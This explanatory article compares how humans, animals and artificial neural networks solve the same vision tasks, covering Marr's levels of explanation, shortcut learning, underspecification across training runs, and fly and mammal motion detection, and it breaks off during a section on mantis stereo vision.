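# How humans, animals and artificial networks solve the same vision tasks in different ways, and what comparing them shows

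## What does it mean to solve the same vision task in different ways?

Vision means extracting information about the world from images. Humans and other animals do this with eyes and brains. Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples and are loosely modeled on the brain, can now do much of it too, and on some tasks they are at least as accurate as people. Researchers often show the same pictures to people, animals and networks and compare their answers. They do this partly to learn how far people can rely on the networks, and partly because a network that worked like the brain would be convenient to experiment on.

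Two systems can get equally many answers right using different computations. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) make this point about people and networks in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*. They distinguish functional models, which reproduce only a system's behaviour, from mechanistic models, which also reproduce how that behaviour comes about, so a network could be an excellent functional model of human vision but a poor mechanistic one.

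### Task, strategy and mechanism

The usual way to answer this question comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) to distinguish three levels of explanation. The level of computational theory covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because only addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine encodes numbers (in decimal or binary digits, say) and what steps it follows to add them, such as starting from the rightmost digit and carrying. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts that perform these steps. The levels constrain each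 other only loosely. For example, a child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the cash register while sharing none of its parts.

For vision, the corresponding terms are task, strategy and mechanism. A task is the mapping from images to correct answers that someone asks a system to produce, such as from photographs to the names of the animals in them. A strategy is the image information a system uses for the task and how it combines that information into an answer. A mechanism is the parts and operations inside the system that carry out the strategy.

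Whether networks solve vision tasks as people do is mostly a question about strategy. Neurons and computer chips are physically different, and experimenters make the task the same by giving people and networks the same pictures and the same list of possible answers. Outside the laboratory, it is doubtful that the task is the same. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, point out that human vision evolved for survival, not for finding tumours in CT scans.

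Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two algorithms for working out depth from the small differences between the left and right eyes' images. Both algorithms addressed the same task and followed the same theory of it. Experiments on human perception persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain does not use the first algorithm but does use something roughly like the second. The experiments could distinguish the two because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they depend on. Much of the work that compares people with networks relies on that observation.

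Not everyone accepts the three levels, and their number is partly a matter of convenience. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) listed four, separating the mechanisms an algorithm relies on from the hardware underneath. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A programmer chose the cash register's algorithm and could write it down. Researchers have to infer a network's strategy, because nobody chose it and it exists only in the strengths of a great many connections.

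### Networks and how they learn

A network turns an image into an answer through a series of layers. The image enters as a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. Each layer has many units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after an extra step such as replacing negative sums with zero. The pattern of activity that an image produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the image. In a network that names objects, the last layer has one unit per category, and the most active unit gives the answer.

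At the start the weights are random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses. In each training step, the network processes an image with a known label, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from that label. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the last layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The best-known training set is ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that a network has to sort into a thousand categories. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the rise of the method to 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outdid all earlier programs on ImageNet.

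Training doesn't specify a strategy. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, so any weights that produce the right outputs will do, whatever information in the image they use. Training does tend to favour some cues, which are properties of an image, such as shape, texture or colour, that help to predict the right answer.

The two main kinds of network differ in how much of the image can affect a unit's activity. That part of the image is called the unit's receptive field, a term neuroscientists also use for neurons. In a convolutional network, a first-layer unit receives input from a small patch, say 3 by 3 pixels. The network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position, so a filter for vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the image. If each unit in later layers covers 3 by 3 units in the layer below, a second-layer unit depends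 on 5 by 5 pixels, a third-layer unit on 7 by 7, and so on for higher layers. Many of these networks also have pooling steps, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so exact positions matter less.

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards. A calculation called attention determines how much information it uses from each, based on what the patches contain. Yuille and Kersten write that convolutional units have receptive fields of fixed size that capture only local context, while attention spans the image and adapts to it. Transformers have increasingly displaced convolutional networks, though hybrids exist and the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, in Dive into Deep Learning, still describes the older design as a cornerstone of the field.

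### The ventral stream

Researchers most often compare these networks with the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. In primates it runs from the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* describes how neurons' responses change along this path. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as a line at a particular angle. Further along, receptive fields get larger and the features more complex, and in the later stages some cells respond selectively to faces or hands. IT cortex also tolerates changes in an object's position, size, pose and background. People and macaques recognise objects quickly and accurately, even in pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second, according to *Deep Neural Networks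 Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*.

Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex by design. In the mid-twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel found that some cells in the V1 of cats respond to a bar at one location, while others respond to the same bar at several nearby locations. Fukushima built both kinds of cell into a computer model in 1980, and modern convolutional networks closely resemble that model. Lindsay sensibly concludes that only similarities nobody built in can be evidence that a network computes as the brain does.

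The stream is also less orderly than textbooks suggest. Researchers still dispute whether recognition follows a hierarchy beyond the first visual areas, according to *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*. The steps also need not occur in the same areas in every species. In *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025) studied a close relative of the primates. They could read an object's identity from the tree shrew's V2 about as accurately as other researchers can from the posterior part of a macaque's IT cortex.

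### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose someone trains three solvers to tell squares from circles, using images in which every square is red and every circle is blue. One solver uses only shape. Another uses only colour, answering "square" to red things and "circle" to blue ones. The third uses both cues, gives them equal weight and guesses when they conflict.

| Image | In the training set? | Shape only | Colour only | Both cues equally |
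|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | square | square | square |
| Blue circle | yes | circle | circle | circle |
| Blue square | no | square | circle | guesses |
| Red circle | no | circle | square | guesses |

All three score 100% on red squares and blue circles, however many of these images they are tested on. Their scores differ only on blue squares and red circles. If the correct answer depends on shape, they score 100%, 0% and, on average, 50% on those images.

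A solver can tell squares from circles by computing a × shape + b × colour, where shape is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a and b are weights it has learned. It answers "square" if the result is above zero and "circle" if it is below. A red square gives a + b and a blue circle gives −(a + b). If the training images are all red squares and blue circles, every pair of weights with a positive sum earns a perfect score, so infinitely many strategies fit the images.

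A blue square gives a − b, so the answer shows only which cue has more weight. A solver with a shape weight of a = 0.4 and a colour weight of b = 0.6 uses both cues, yet it answers all four kinds of image as the colour-only solver does. A grey square, for example, would distinguish them. Its colour doesn't help, so the colour-only solver has to guess, while the solver that uses both cues still answers "square".

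Red squares and blue circles are familiar images here. A particular one may be new to the solver, but it comes from the same source as the training set. Machine learning researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so an accidental link between colour and shape appears in both. Blue squares and red circles are out-of-distribution images, meaning test images that differ systematically from those a system was trained on. Whether an image is out of distribution depends on what the system has seen before. A blue square can be out of distribution for a network but ordinary for most people, who have seen many of them.

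In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the images in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It did very well on new images of the same kind. When location no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by location, whereas people typically go by shape.

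Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on familiar images but fails on out-of-distribution ones. They concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and nothing in the training images identifies shape as the right answer. An out-of-distribution test therefore needs a correct answer that people can agree on. Pure white noise would be a poor test because, although it would be unfamiliar to the network, no response to it would be right or wrong.

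High accuracy on familiar images shows that a system has some strategy that works on images of that kind, but not which strategy it is. Geirhos and colleagues call the tempting inference from human-like accuracy to a human-like strategy the "same strategy assumption", and they place the mistake at Marr's level of algorithms. People expect the hardware to differ, but they find it much harder to imagine solving a difficult problem in a way other than their own.

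### The same at what level of detail?

Better test images do not settle everything, because "the same strategy" can mean different things. Suppose two solvers both use only colour. One answers "square" to anything red and "circle" to everything else, while the other answers "circle" to anything blue and "square" to everything else. They agree on every row of the table, but the first would call a green square a circle and the second would call it a square. Their strategies are the same if the question is whether they use shape or colour, but different if the question is how they will classify green squares.

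Computer scientists have met this problem with algorithms. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others can use repeated subtraction, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, or division. For 48 and 18, the first version takes four subtractions and the second takes three divisions, and both arrive at 6. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, observe that most mathematicians would call either version the Euclidean algorithm, while a programmer who cares about speed has good reason to distinguish them. They conclude that there is no all-purpose definition of "the same algorithm", because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on what one wants them for.

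Whether two networks solve a task in the same way can depend on how abstractly their methods are described. A recent example is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier studies found that some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, while others average the two points on the circle, which suggested that networks learn different algorithms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) showed that both methods are versions of one more abstract procedure, in which groups of units each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates and the overlap between the sets determines the answer. The earlier findings remain correct as a more detailed description of how the networks differ.

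One could keep climbing, of course, until every system that gives the right answers counts as the same. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* names that as one extreme, with the view that no two programs are ever the same at the other. What keeps the choice of level from being a free-for-all is that a description at any level can still be false of a given system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an exact test. Let L(i) be the state a system ends up in after someone makes a change i inside it, and H(j) the state that a simpler description of the system predicts after a change j. The description holds if there is a translation τ of states and a translation ω of changes such that

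τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. In words, changing the system and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating the change and applying it to the description. By this standard a small network of thirteen variables, full of matrix multiplications, can implement a circuit of seven variables that does nothing but check whether pairs of values match.

In the example of the squares and circles, the description "finds the colour, then names the shape that goes with it" implies a prediction about a solver's internal workings. If the solver is shown a red square and its internal signal for colour is changed from red to blue, its answer should change from "square" to "circle". The same intervention would not change the shape-only solver's answer, assuming that solver has a colour signal at all.

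## Why does one vision task have several solutions?

Colour and shape went together in the example of the red squares and blue circles because someone had arranged the images that way. Photographs also contain cues that go together, but these cues have common causes. A cat has its outline, fur and colouring because it is a cat, and it often appears on a sofa because many cats live in houses. Each of these cues helps predict the label "cat", so a system can ignore several of them and still be right most of the time.

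People also judge depth from several cues, such as the differences between the two eyes' images, shading, texture and motion. Yuille and Kersten describe studies in which people combined some of these cues by weighted averaging. If one cue indicates that a surface is 100 cm away, another indicates 110 cm, and the first has four times the weight of the second, the average is 102 cm. If both cues indicate 100 cm, the average is 100 cm whatever the weights are. Outside the laboratory the cues usually roughly agree, so we can learn very little about the weights from people's correct answers.

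The cues can lead to different answers on unusual images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. A system that relies on shape should recognise the cat, while one that relies on texture may not. But hairless cats are rare, so a network that misses them loses almost no accuracy.

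### What the training images leave open

Even a million photographs are a tiny sample of the images a network could receive. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on new images from the same source. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many studies, has about 25 million weights, roughly twenty for every training image in ImageNet. This ratio suggests, though only roughly, how much the training images leave undetermined.

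Some shortcuts arise because the training images favour them. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink records a doctor's judgement, which may reflect information missing from the picture, so a network trained for the highest possible accuracy has to use it. This differs from underspecification, where the training images favour no strategy over the others and something else determines which one the network learns.

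### How learning picks a cue

Often the learning procedure settles it. Suppose a classifier has to output s, which is +1 for one category and −1 for the other. It receives two cues, x₁ = 3s and x₂ = s. Both identify the category perfectly, but the first is three times as strong, as a high-contrast pattern might be beside a faint one. The classifier's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (3w₁ + w₂)s, so it is right on every training image as long as

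3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of weights fit, as with the squares and circles. The pair (⅓, 0) uses only the first cue, (0, 1) uses only the second, and the rest use both.

If the loss is half the squared error, ½(3w₁ + w₂ − 1)², its slope is 3(3w₁ + w₂ − 1) in the direction of w₁ and 3w₁ + w₂ − 1 in the direction of w₂, so each step of gradient descent changes w₁ three times as much as w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₁ therefore stays three times as large as w₂. Substituting w₁ = 3w₂ into 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives 10w₂ = 1, so training ends at (0.3, 0.1). With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes the weights to (0.15, 0.05), which gives half the right output, and the second takes them to (0.225, 0.075), which gives three quarters. Once the output is right, the slope is zero and learning stops, however unequal the weights are.

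These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit, at 0.10, compared with 0.11 for (⅓, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). D'Amour and colleagues analyze a larger model using the same fact, that gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit.

The stronger cue supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the answer and the weaker one supplies 0.1. A cue that is three times as strong has nine times the influence because its weight grows three times as fast and then multiplies a value three times as large. If the cues conflict, so that x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With both signs reversed it is −0.8, so the classifier follows the stronger cue in both cases.

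The result depends on where the weights start. From (0, 0.5), gradient descent ends at (0.15, 0.55), which also fits the training images perfectly. But when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, this classifier outputs 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so it follows the weaker cue, x₂.

The example leaves out a lot, including the loss that networks usually train with when they learn to name objects. Under that loss, cross-entropy, the weights keep growing instead of settling. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that such training finds the classifier with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between its decision boundary and the nearest training examples. In the example, that classifier has the same three-to-one ratio of weights, so leaving out cross-entropy matters little here.

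Noise in the cues makes more difference. Hermann and colleagues used pairs of cues that were each right only some of the time, and found that linear classifiers, which like this one just add up weighted inputs, hardly favoured the stronger cue. That is compatible with the derivation, because when two cues are wrong on different images, a classifier can learn from the training set how reliable each one is and make up for a faint cue with a larger weight. The bias returned when Hermann and colleagues added a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and it grew with more layers.

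A linear classifier can still favour a cue that is common in the training set, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. Suppose waterbirds photographed over water make up 45% of the training images and waterbirds over land make up 5%, with landbirds making up the rest. In the simplest version of their analysis, where the groups' average images are unrelated to one another and equally strong, the weight that the trained classifier gives to resembling a group's average is

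p / (p + v),

where p is the group's share of the training images and v is the variance of the images within groups. If v is 0.05, the weights are 0.9 for waterbirds over water and 0.5 for waterbirds over land. If the images within each group were identical, v would be zero and both weights would be 1, however lopsided the training set. So the variety within each group, which is considerable in real photographs, is part of what keeps the common cue dominant after training. The proof covers linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. In real photographs, the shortcut predicted the label less well than the intended cue but was easier for the network to pick up.

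### Which cues do networks learn?

The two-cue classifier is also given its cues, whereas a network has to compute them from pixels. To find out which cues a trained network represents, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks on sets of images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. They then trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to identify each property from the activity in a layer of the network.

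In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, one cue was always much easier to read from the network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Untrained networks had the same ranking, so training tends to strengthen the cue that is easiest to read at the start. In some layers, the other cue became even harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to favour texture over shape, however, so the ranking is not the same for all networks.

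A decoder shows what information a layer holds, which may differ from what the network uses. To test what the network uses, Hermann and Lampinen ran a second experiment with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. Half of each string held an easy cue, which a single layer could extract, and the other half held a hard cue, which required comparing digits. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time.

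Hermann and colleagues call these two qualities of a cue its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape giving a hint about the label. The network tended to rely on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable hint. This may help explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, the network's accuracy rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

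Availability also depends on the network. Paren compared small transformers with plain networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The inputs were strings of digits, and the label depended on whether a hidden subset of the digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Longer strings made the rule harder to find. The transformers coped better when the rule was unreliable but struggled with complicated rules, even highly reliable ones. The plain networks showed the opposite pattern. Architecture may not explain the whole difference, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and the two kinds of network were trained under different settings. The results still suggest that two networks could learn different cues from the same training set because of how they are built, but results on strings of digits may not carry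 over to photographs.

### The same network trained twice

Networks usually start from random weights, and the two-cue classifier showed that these weights can determine which strategy a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. They tested all fifty networks on ordinary photographs, heavily altered ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

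| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on altered ones. Results still varied with the seed for a larger network first trained on about 300 million images, so much more training data did not remove the problem.

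Networks with similar scores can also disagree on many images. On average, any two of the fifty networks gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because networks that are wrong three quarters of the time can be wrong in many different ways. But all fifty did badly on pixelated images, scoring far lower than on unaltered ones, so the different seeds seem to have produced variants of one fragile strategy.

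When test images come from the same source as the training images, the differences in score between training runs are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The networks got different images wrong, and their errors on different images were almost unrelated. One photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were unrelated, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Jordan did find real differences in quality between networks when the test images came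 from a different source than the training images.

Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights can produce as much disagreement between trained networks as changing the whole random seed, although this depended on how long training lasted. Longer training does not make the networks more alike. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports similar variation between networks trained for 50 and 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10.

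The networks also differ internally. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in their starting weights. They showed each network 1,000 pictures and measured how different the activity in each layer was for every pair of pictures. Then they calculated how much of the variation in these differences any two networks shared. The networks agreed closely in the first layer. By the last layer of one convolutional design, the shared variation had dropped to 44%, although all ten copies scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. That is about as low as for networks trained on separate photographs of the same categories. The shared variation fell to 71% in a second design. In AlexNet, it fell to 62% in one of the later layers and recovered to 84% in the layer before the output.

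The networks agreed fairly well on which categories lie close together, and differed mostly in how they arranged the pictures within a category. This makes sense, since the loss depends on whether a network tells cats from ships, not on which two cats it treats as most alike. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average activity for each category, agreement for the first design rose from 44% to 88%. The size of the effect also depends on the distance measure, and another common one gave 74% instead of 44%.

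Mehrer and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should test a group of networks, as they would a group of participants in an experiment. How much this matters depends on the layer. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* notes that copies of AlexNet agree almost perfectly at the layer that best predicted V4 neurons, with a consistency above 0.95 out of 1. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares brain-alignment scores, which measure how well a network's activity matches recorded brain activity. Across five random starts, the scores for V1 and V2 had a standard deviation of at most 0.006, while a trained and an untrained network differed by 0.031 at V1. In IT cortex, every kind of network scored below 0.01, and most of the ranges overlapped.

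### One function, many codes

Two networks with different internal activity may still follow the same strategy. In the simplest case, a network's units swap places along with their connections, and the network computes exactly what it did before, although the unit in a given position now responds to different images. Doubling a unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged, as does replacing a unit with two copies whose outgoing weights are half as large.

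Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps can produce the same outputs from very different hidden activity. The network's output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁x is the activity of the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. The hidden activity can therefore take almost any form. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits, they made the activity for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

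Braun and colleagues looked for a reason why ordinary training doesn't produce codes like the elephant. They found that requiring resistance to noise in the weights rules such codes out, while requiring accuracy on new data or resistance to noisy inputs does not. Suppose a hidden unit has an activity of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so it contributes 1 to the output. An activity of 10 and a weight of 0.1 contribute the same amount. But if the outgoing weight is off by 0.1, the contribution changes by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Making the activity very small doesn't help, because the outgoing weight then has to be large, and it magnifies any error in the incoming weights. In their linear network, the codes that withstand this noise best all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and the task determines that pattern. Connections in the brain fluctuate, so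 brains may also be under pressure to use noise-resistant codes. The proof covers only the linear case, though simulations with the digit-reading network were consistent with it.

### Different eyes and different lives

People and networks also take in images differently. A standard network receives the whole image at once, equally sharp everywhere. The human retina gives sharp vision only near the centre of gaze, so people move their eyes several times a second and piece a scene together from successive glances. Something seen out of the corner of the eye is harder to identify when other objects are near it, an effect called crowding. Objects further from the centre of gaze interfere more than closer ones. Lonnqvist and colleagues attribute this difference to the uneven spread of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which models usually leave out.

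Brains also have to run on little energy and limited memory, and Yuille and Kersten suggest that human vision uses strategies that save energy. One apparent drawback is that people who are concentrating on something else can fail to notice a gorilla in the room, a mistake Yuille and Kersten would not expect a computer vision system to make.

Mistakes have different consequences for networks and animals. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability a network gives the correct label, so the penalty is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a similar breed of dog or to a truck. An animal loses nothing by mistaking one harmless snake for another, but mistaking a dangerous snake for a stick could kill it. People also learn to see over years of moving around and handling things, mostly without labels, while a network trained on ImageNet learns from labelled still photographs.

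These differences make it hard to say why a particular network departs from human vision. Lonnqvist and colleagues take up the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument that people and networks should be compared under similar limits. If a network relies on texture because texture happened to be reliable in its training photographs, it would be unfair to conclude that networks in general process images differently from people. Training the same network on other images would show whether the difference remains.

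## Do animals solve the same visual problem in different ways?

Different animals solve the same visual tasks in different ways. Insects and mammals can both detect motion and judge depth, though their eyes and brains have little in common. Biologists have compared such solutions for decades, and Lonnqvist and colleagues propose adding artificial networks to the comparison as another visual species.

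### Which way is it moving?

A single light-sensitive cell can detect that a point has become brighter, but not which way something moved. To detect the direction, a later cell has to combine signals from at least two neighbouring points. *From Photons to Behaviors* recounts how Hassenstein and Reichardt worked out one mechanism for this by studying how walking beetles steer in response to moving patterns. Barlow and Levick proposed another for the rabbit's retina. In both mechanisms, the cell receives one of the two signals after a delay.

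Suppose a cell should respond to motion from left to right. Let L(t) and R(t) be the signals from the left and right points at step t, with a value of 1 if a spot of light is there and 0 if not. The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector delays the left signal by one step and multiplies it by the right one:

output(t) = L(t − 1) × R(t)

If the spot is on the left at step 1 and on the right at step 2, the output at step 2 is 1 × 1 = 1. If the spot moves the other way, the delayed left signal and the right signal never coincide, so the output stays at 0.

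The Barlow–Levick detector delays the right signal and uses it to suppress the left one. In a version that uses division, with 9 as an arbitrary strength of suppression,

output(t) = L(t) / (1 + 9R(t − 1)).

When the spot moves right, the left signal arrives before any suppression, so the output at step 1 is 1. When it moves left, it reaches the left point at step 2, while the suppression from step 1 is active, so the output is only 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

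Both detectors respond to rightward motion, and their predicted responses to smoothly moving stripes are identical. To distinguish them, researchers flash a light at one point and then at a neighbouring point, and compare the response with the sum of the responses to each flash alone.

| Flashes | Hassenstein–Reichardt | Barlow–Levick |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 1 |
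| Left, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 0.1 |

The first detector responds more than the sum when the flashes follow its preferred direction, while the second responds less than the sum when they go against its own.

Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, ran this test on the fruit fly's T4 and T5 cells, the first cells in its visual system that respond selectively to one direction of motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and flies cannot see motion when both are blocked. Haag and colleagues used a telescope to aim the flashes at neighbouring points of the fly's eye. They found that each type of cell uses both mechanisms. The extra response that Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector predicts occurs on the side where motion in the preferred direction enters the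 cell's receptive field, and Barlow and Levick's suppression occurs on the opposite side.

In T5 cells that respond to upward motion, flashed spots 5 degrees wide revealed suppression but hardly any extra response, while spots 8 degrees wide revealed both. An experiment with only the smaller spots would have supported the Barlow–Levick detector.

Real circuits also contain parts that neither detector includes. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (2026) reports that T4 and T5 cells become less selective when researchers block two types of feedback neuron. Delayed suppression still seems central. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes artificial networks built from the fly's wiring diagram. In the networks that did their task best, T4 units detected motion by combining fast excitation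 with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position, as experiments on flies had suggested.

The mammalian retina relies heavily on inhibition to detect the direction of motion. Its starburst amacrine cells inhibit the ganglion cells that carry signals to the brain. According to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, this inhibition is strong when something moves against a ganglion cell's preferred direction and weaker when it moves the other way. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* recounts that when researchers removed the starburst cells from mice and rabbits, these ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity and the animals lost the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The starburst cells' own branches respond more to motion away from the cell body than towards it, so part of the computation happens before the signal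 reaches the ganglion cells.

The two circuits still share a common design, which Borst and Helmstaedter (2015) described in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*. Both process brightening and darkening in separate pathways, and each pathway compares signals with different timing. The pathways then converge on four groups of cells, each for a different direction. Whether flies and mammals detect motion in the same way therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm.

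Insects and mammals have developed separately for about 550 million years, according to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*. They may have inherited their similar motion-vision circuit from a common ancestor or evolved it independently, and Borst and Helmstaedter left both possibilities open (Medical Xpress, 2015). Borst assumes that it is the best circuit neurons can form for detecting motion, with the fewest cells and the least energy. Independent evolution would be good evidence for this, since two lineages would have arrived at the same design. Inheritance would be weaker evidence, because a circuit can survive without being the best possible.

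### Depth from two eyes

Stereo vision, which uses the differences between the two eyes' images to judge depth, has evolved independently at least five times. A nearby object appears in a different direction to each eye, and the angle between these directions, called disparity, shrinks with distance. For a praying mantis whose eyes are 7 mm apart, an object straight ahead has a disparity of about 16 degrees at 2.5 cm and 8 degrees at 5 cm.

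To work out disparity in this way, a visual system has to match each point in one eye's image with the corresponding point in the other's. People do this mainly by comparing patterns of light and dark, and human stereo vision computes something close to the following sum. A small patch of the left eye's image might contain four dots, bright, dark, dark and bright, written as +1, −1, −1 and +1. Multiplying each value by the value in the same place in a patch of the right eye's image and adding the results gives 4 if the patches match, −4 if every dot has the opposite brightness, and 0 on average if the patches are unrelated.

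Real scenes contain many patches that look alike. Two identical objects produce two images in each eye, which can be paired between the eyes in four ways, two of them false. *Stereopsis without correspondence* (Read, 2023) describes how computer programs use the wider scene to rule out false matches. For example, a program may assume that depth usually changes gradually and that each point has only one match. Primate brains seem to do something similar in areas beyond V1.

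Praying mantises use stereo vision to judge when prey is close enough to strike, a few centimetres away. Nityananda, Tarawneh and colleagues studied this by fitting mantises with tiny 3D glasses (*Insect stereopsis demonstrated using a 3D insect cinema*, 2016). Polarising filters let too much of each picture through to the wrong eye, but coloured filters worked.

The same group then used the glasses to find out what mantises compare between the two eyes' images. In *A Novel Form of Stereo Vision in the Praying Mantis* (2018), Nityananda, Tarawneh and colleagues showed mantises a pattern of bright and dark dots on a screen 10 cm away. A patch of dots spiralled in towards the centre. Only its motion made the patch visible, and the disparity between the left and right images made it appear 2.5 cm from the mantis. As a control, the researchers swapped the two images, so that the lines of sight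 no longer met in front of the screen. Mantises struck more often when the patch appeared to be within reach, and people did about as well on a version of the task adapted for human eyes.

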